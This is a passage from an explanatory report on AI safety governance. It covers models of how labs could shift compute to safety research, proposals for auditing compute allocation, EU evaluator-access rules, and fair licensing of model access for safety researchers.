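| 95% (they can use all of the freed chips) | 64% | Customers |

The threshold is therefore 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that share of the compute after the takeoff, delaying the takeoff's end would hurt them more than giving up some service now. The threshold rises if regulators let customers lose more service in total, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If regulators triple the permitted loss, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so taking compute from capability research hurts customers less than taking it from their service, however much they could use after the takeoff.

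The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much of its compute the laboratory uses for capability research. The larger that share is, the less progress slows when the laboratory takes one percentage point away. Gan finds that above a share of 64 percent, the extra safety compute should come from capability research in every case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take its extra safety compute from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

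Gan also calculates how much risk extra safety compute would remove. Full speed doesn't reduce service to customers, but each of the other policies below reduces the service they receive during the takeoff by 11.5 percent.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety | 75% |
| Customers give up compute at a constant rate | 58% |
| Customers give up more compute early | 51% |
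| Capability research also gives up compute, and customers can't use freed chips | 50% |

Timing matters because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. The third policy initially devotes more than a third of all compute to safety, then returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Under this policy, it matters less whether the compute comes from customers or research, because cutting research as well as customer use lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

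If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The policy cuts H by about half in both cases.

None of these probabilities is a forecast. Gan takes the 75 percent from an illustration by Lifland and colleagues and assumes that a year's pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent, an assumption that makes safety research very productive. The main example also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share funded by customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

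The model has one laboratory and no prices, so it treats an outside safety team like any other customer. If Anthropic took chips from customers to do more safety research itself, independent researchers might have to pay more or wait longer to use its AI models. If the aim is to widen access, this is another reason to take the chips from capability research instead.

### Measuring and auditing compute use

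A company could get around a minimum share by relabeling its projects. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record who started each job, how many chip-hours it used, and which code and data it involved. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs, counting work that advances both safety and capability as capability work. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as something other than capability work. An outside auditor would check the report.

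Their example shows how a company could shift its compute:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |

Idle chips and customer conversations used for training make up most of the rest. Dean and Larsen's plan mainly aims to slow AI progress, so most of the compute it takes from capability research goes to customers rather than safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

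Companies under such a cap would have a strong incentive to cheat, and Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to stop them. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, auditors could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 64 to 19 percent, but not reliably that safety had risen from 4 to 8 percent. The publication rule works better for a small safety minimum, because anyone can see whether the company has published useful results.

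Audits may be necessary even for rules that do not mention compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It provides for outside auditors, but Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

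Companies that try to agree on limits among themselves also face a legal obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A government rule would reduce this risk, and so would each company raising its safety share independently.

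The most common political objection is that China would overtake American companies that gave up compute they use for capability research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American frontier would give them less to copy, so ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The objection is much weaker against reserving a small minimum share of compute for safety than against a plan that leaves 5 percent for capability research.

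### Legal rights of access

More chips don't help a research team if the developer won't give it access to the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives some outsiders a formal claim to access. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Developers that sign agree to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for large-scale risks before release. They may skip this if a model is about as safe as one already tested, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. After release, they have to give enough evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its visible reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what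 they find.

This is a stronger position than evaluators have when they depend on a developer's goodwill. Free access also solves the problem of price. But the developer still assesses evaluators' applications, and the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute. The rules cover tests of risk, so a researcher who wants the weights or training records for another kind of safety study has no claim to them. The duty to give free access applies only after release, so it does not cover models that developers use only internally. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

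Licensing on fair terms would go further. Companies that own patents needed for a technical standard, such as Wi-Fi, usually promise to license them to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A frontier developer could similarly offer every qualified safety team the same access at a published price. For the study that costs the developer $5,000 to support, a price of $10,000 would cover that cost, and the team that can pay only $20,000 could still afford it. The published price would also stop the developer from charging more when a team wins a grant.

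If developers refused, a government could impose compulsory licenses. One precedent is the 1956 antitrust settlement that required Bell, the American telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries, but had no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out. A license to study a model could fail in the same way if the developer still controlled the training records or the right to publish.

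Patents are easier to license than weights because a patent already describes the invention publicly. A developer that hands over its weights cannot take them back, and a thief who copies them could remove the safeguards. A license would therefore have to give researchers supervised use of the model on secure computers, much as embedded evaluators now work inside Anthropic. Someone would also have to decide which teams qualify and pay for the chips and support staff.

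Developers can object that forced access lowers the return on training a model. The agreements on engineered mice did not reduce the creation of new ones, but frontier models cost far more to make. A license limited to safety research would take little revenue from a developer, as long as it barred researchers from selling the model's services or using its secrets to build a competing model.
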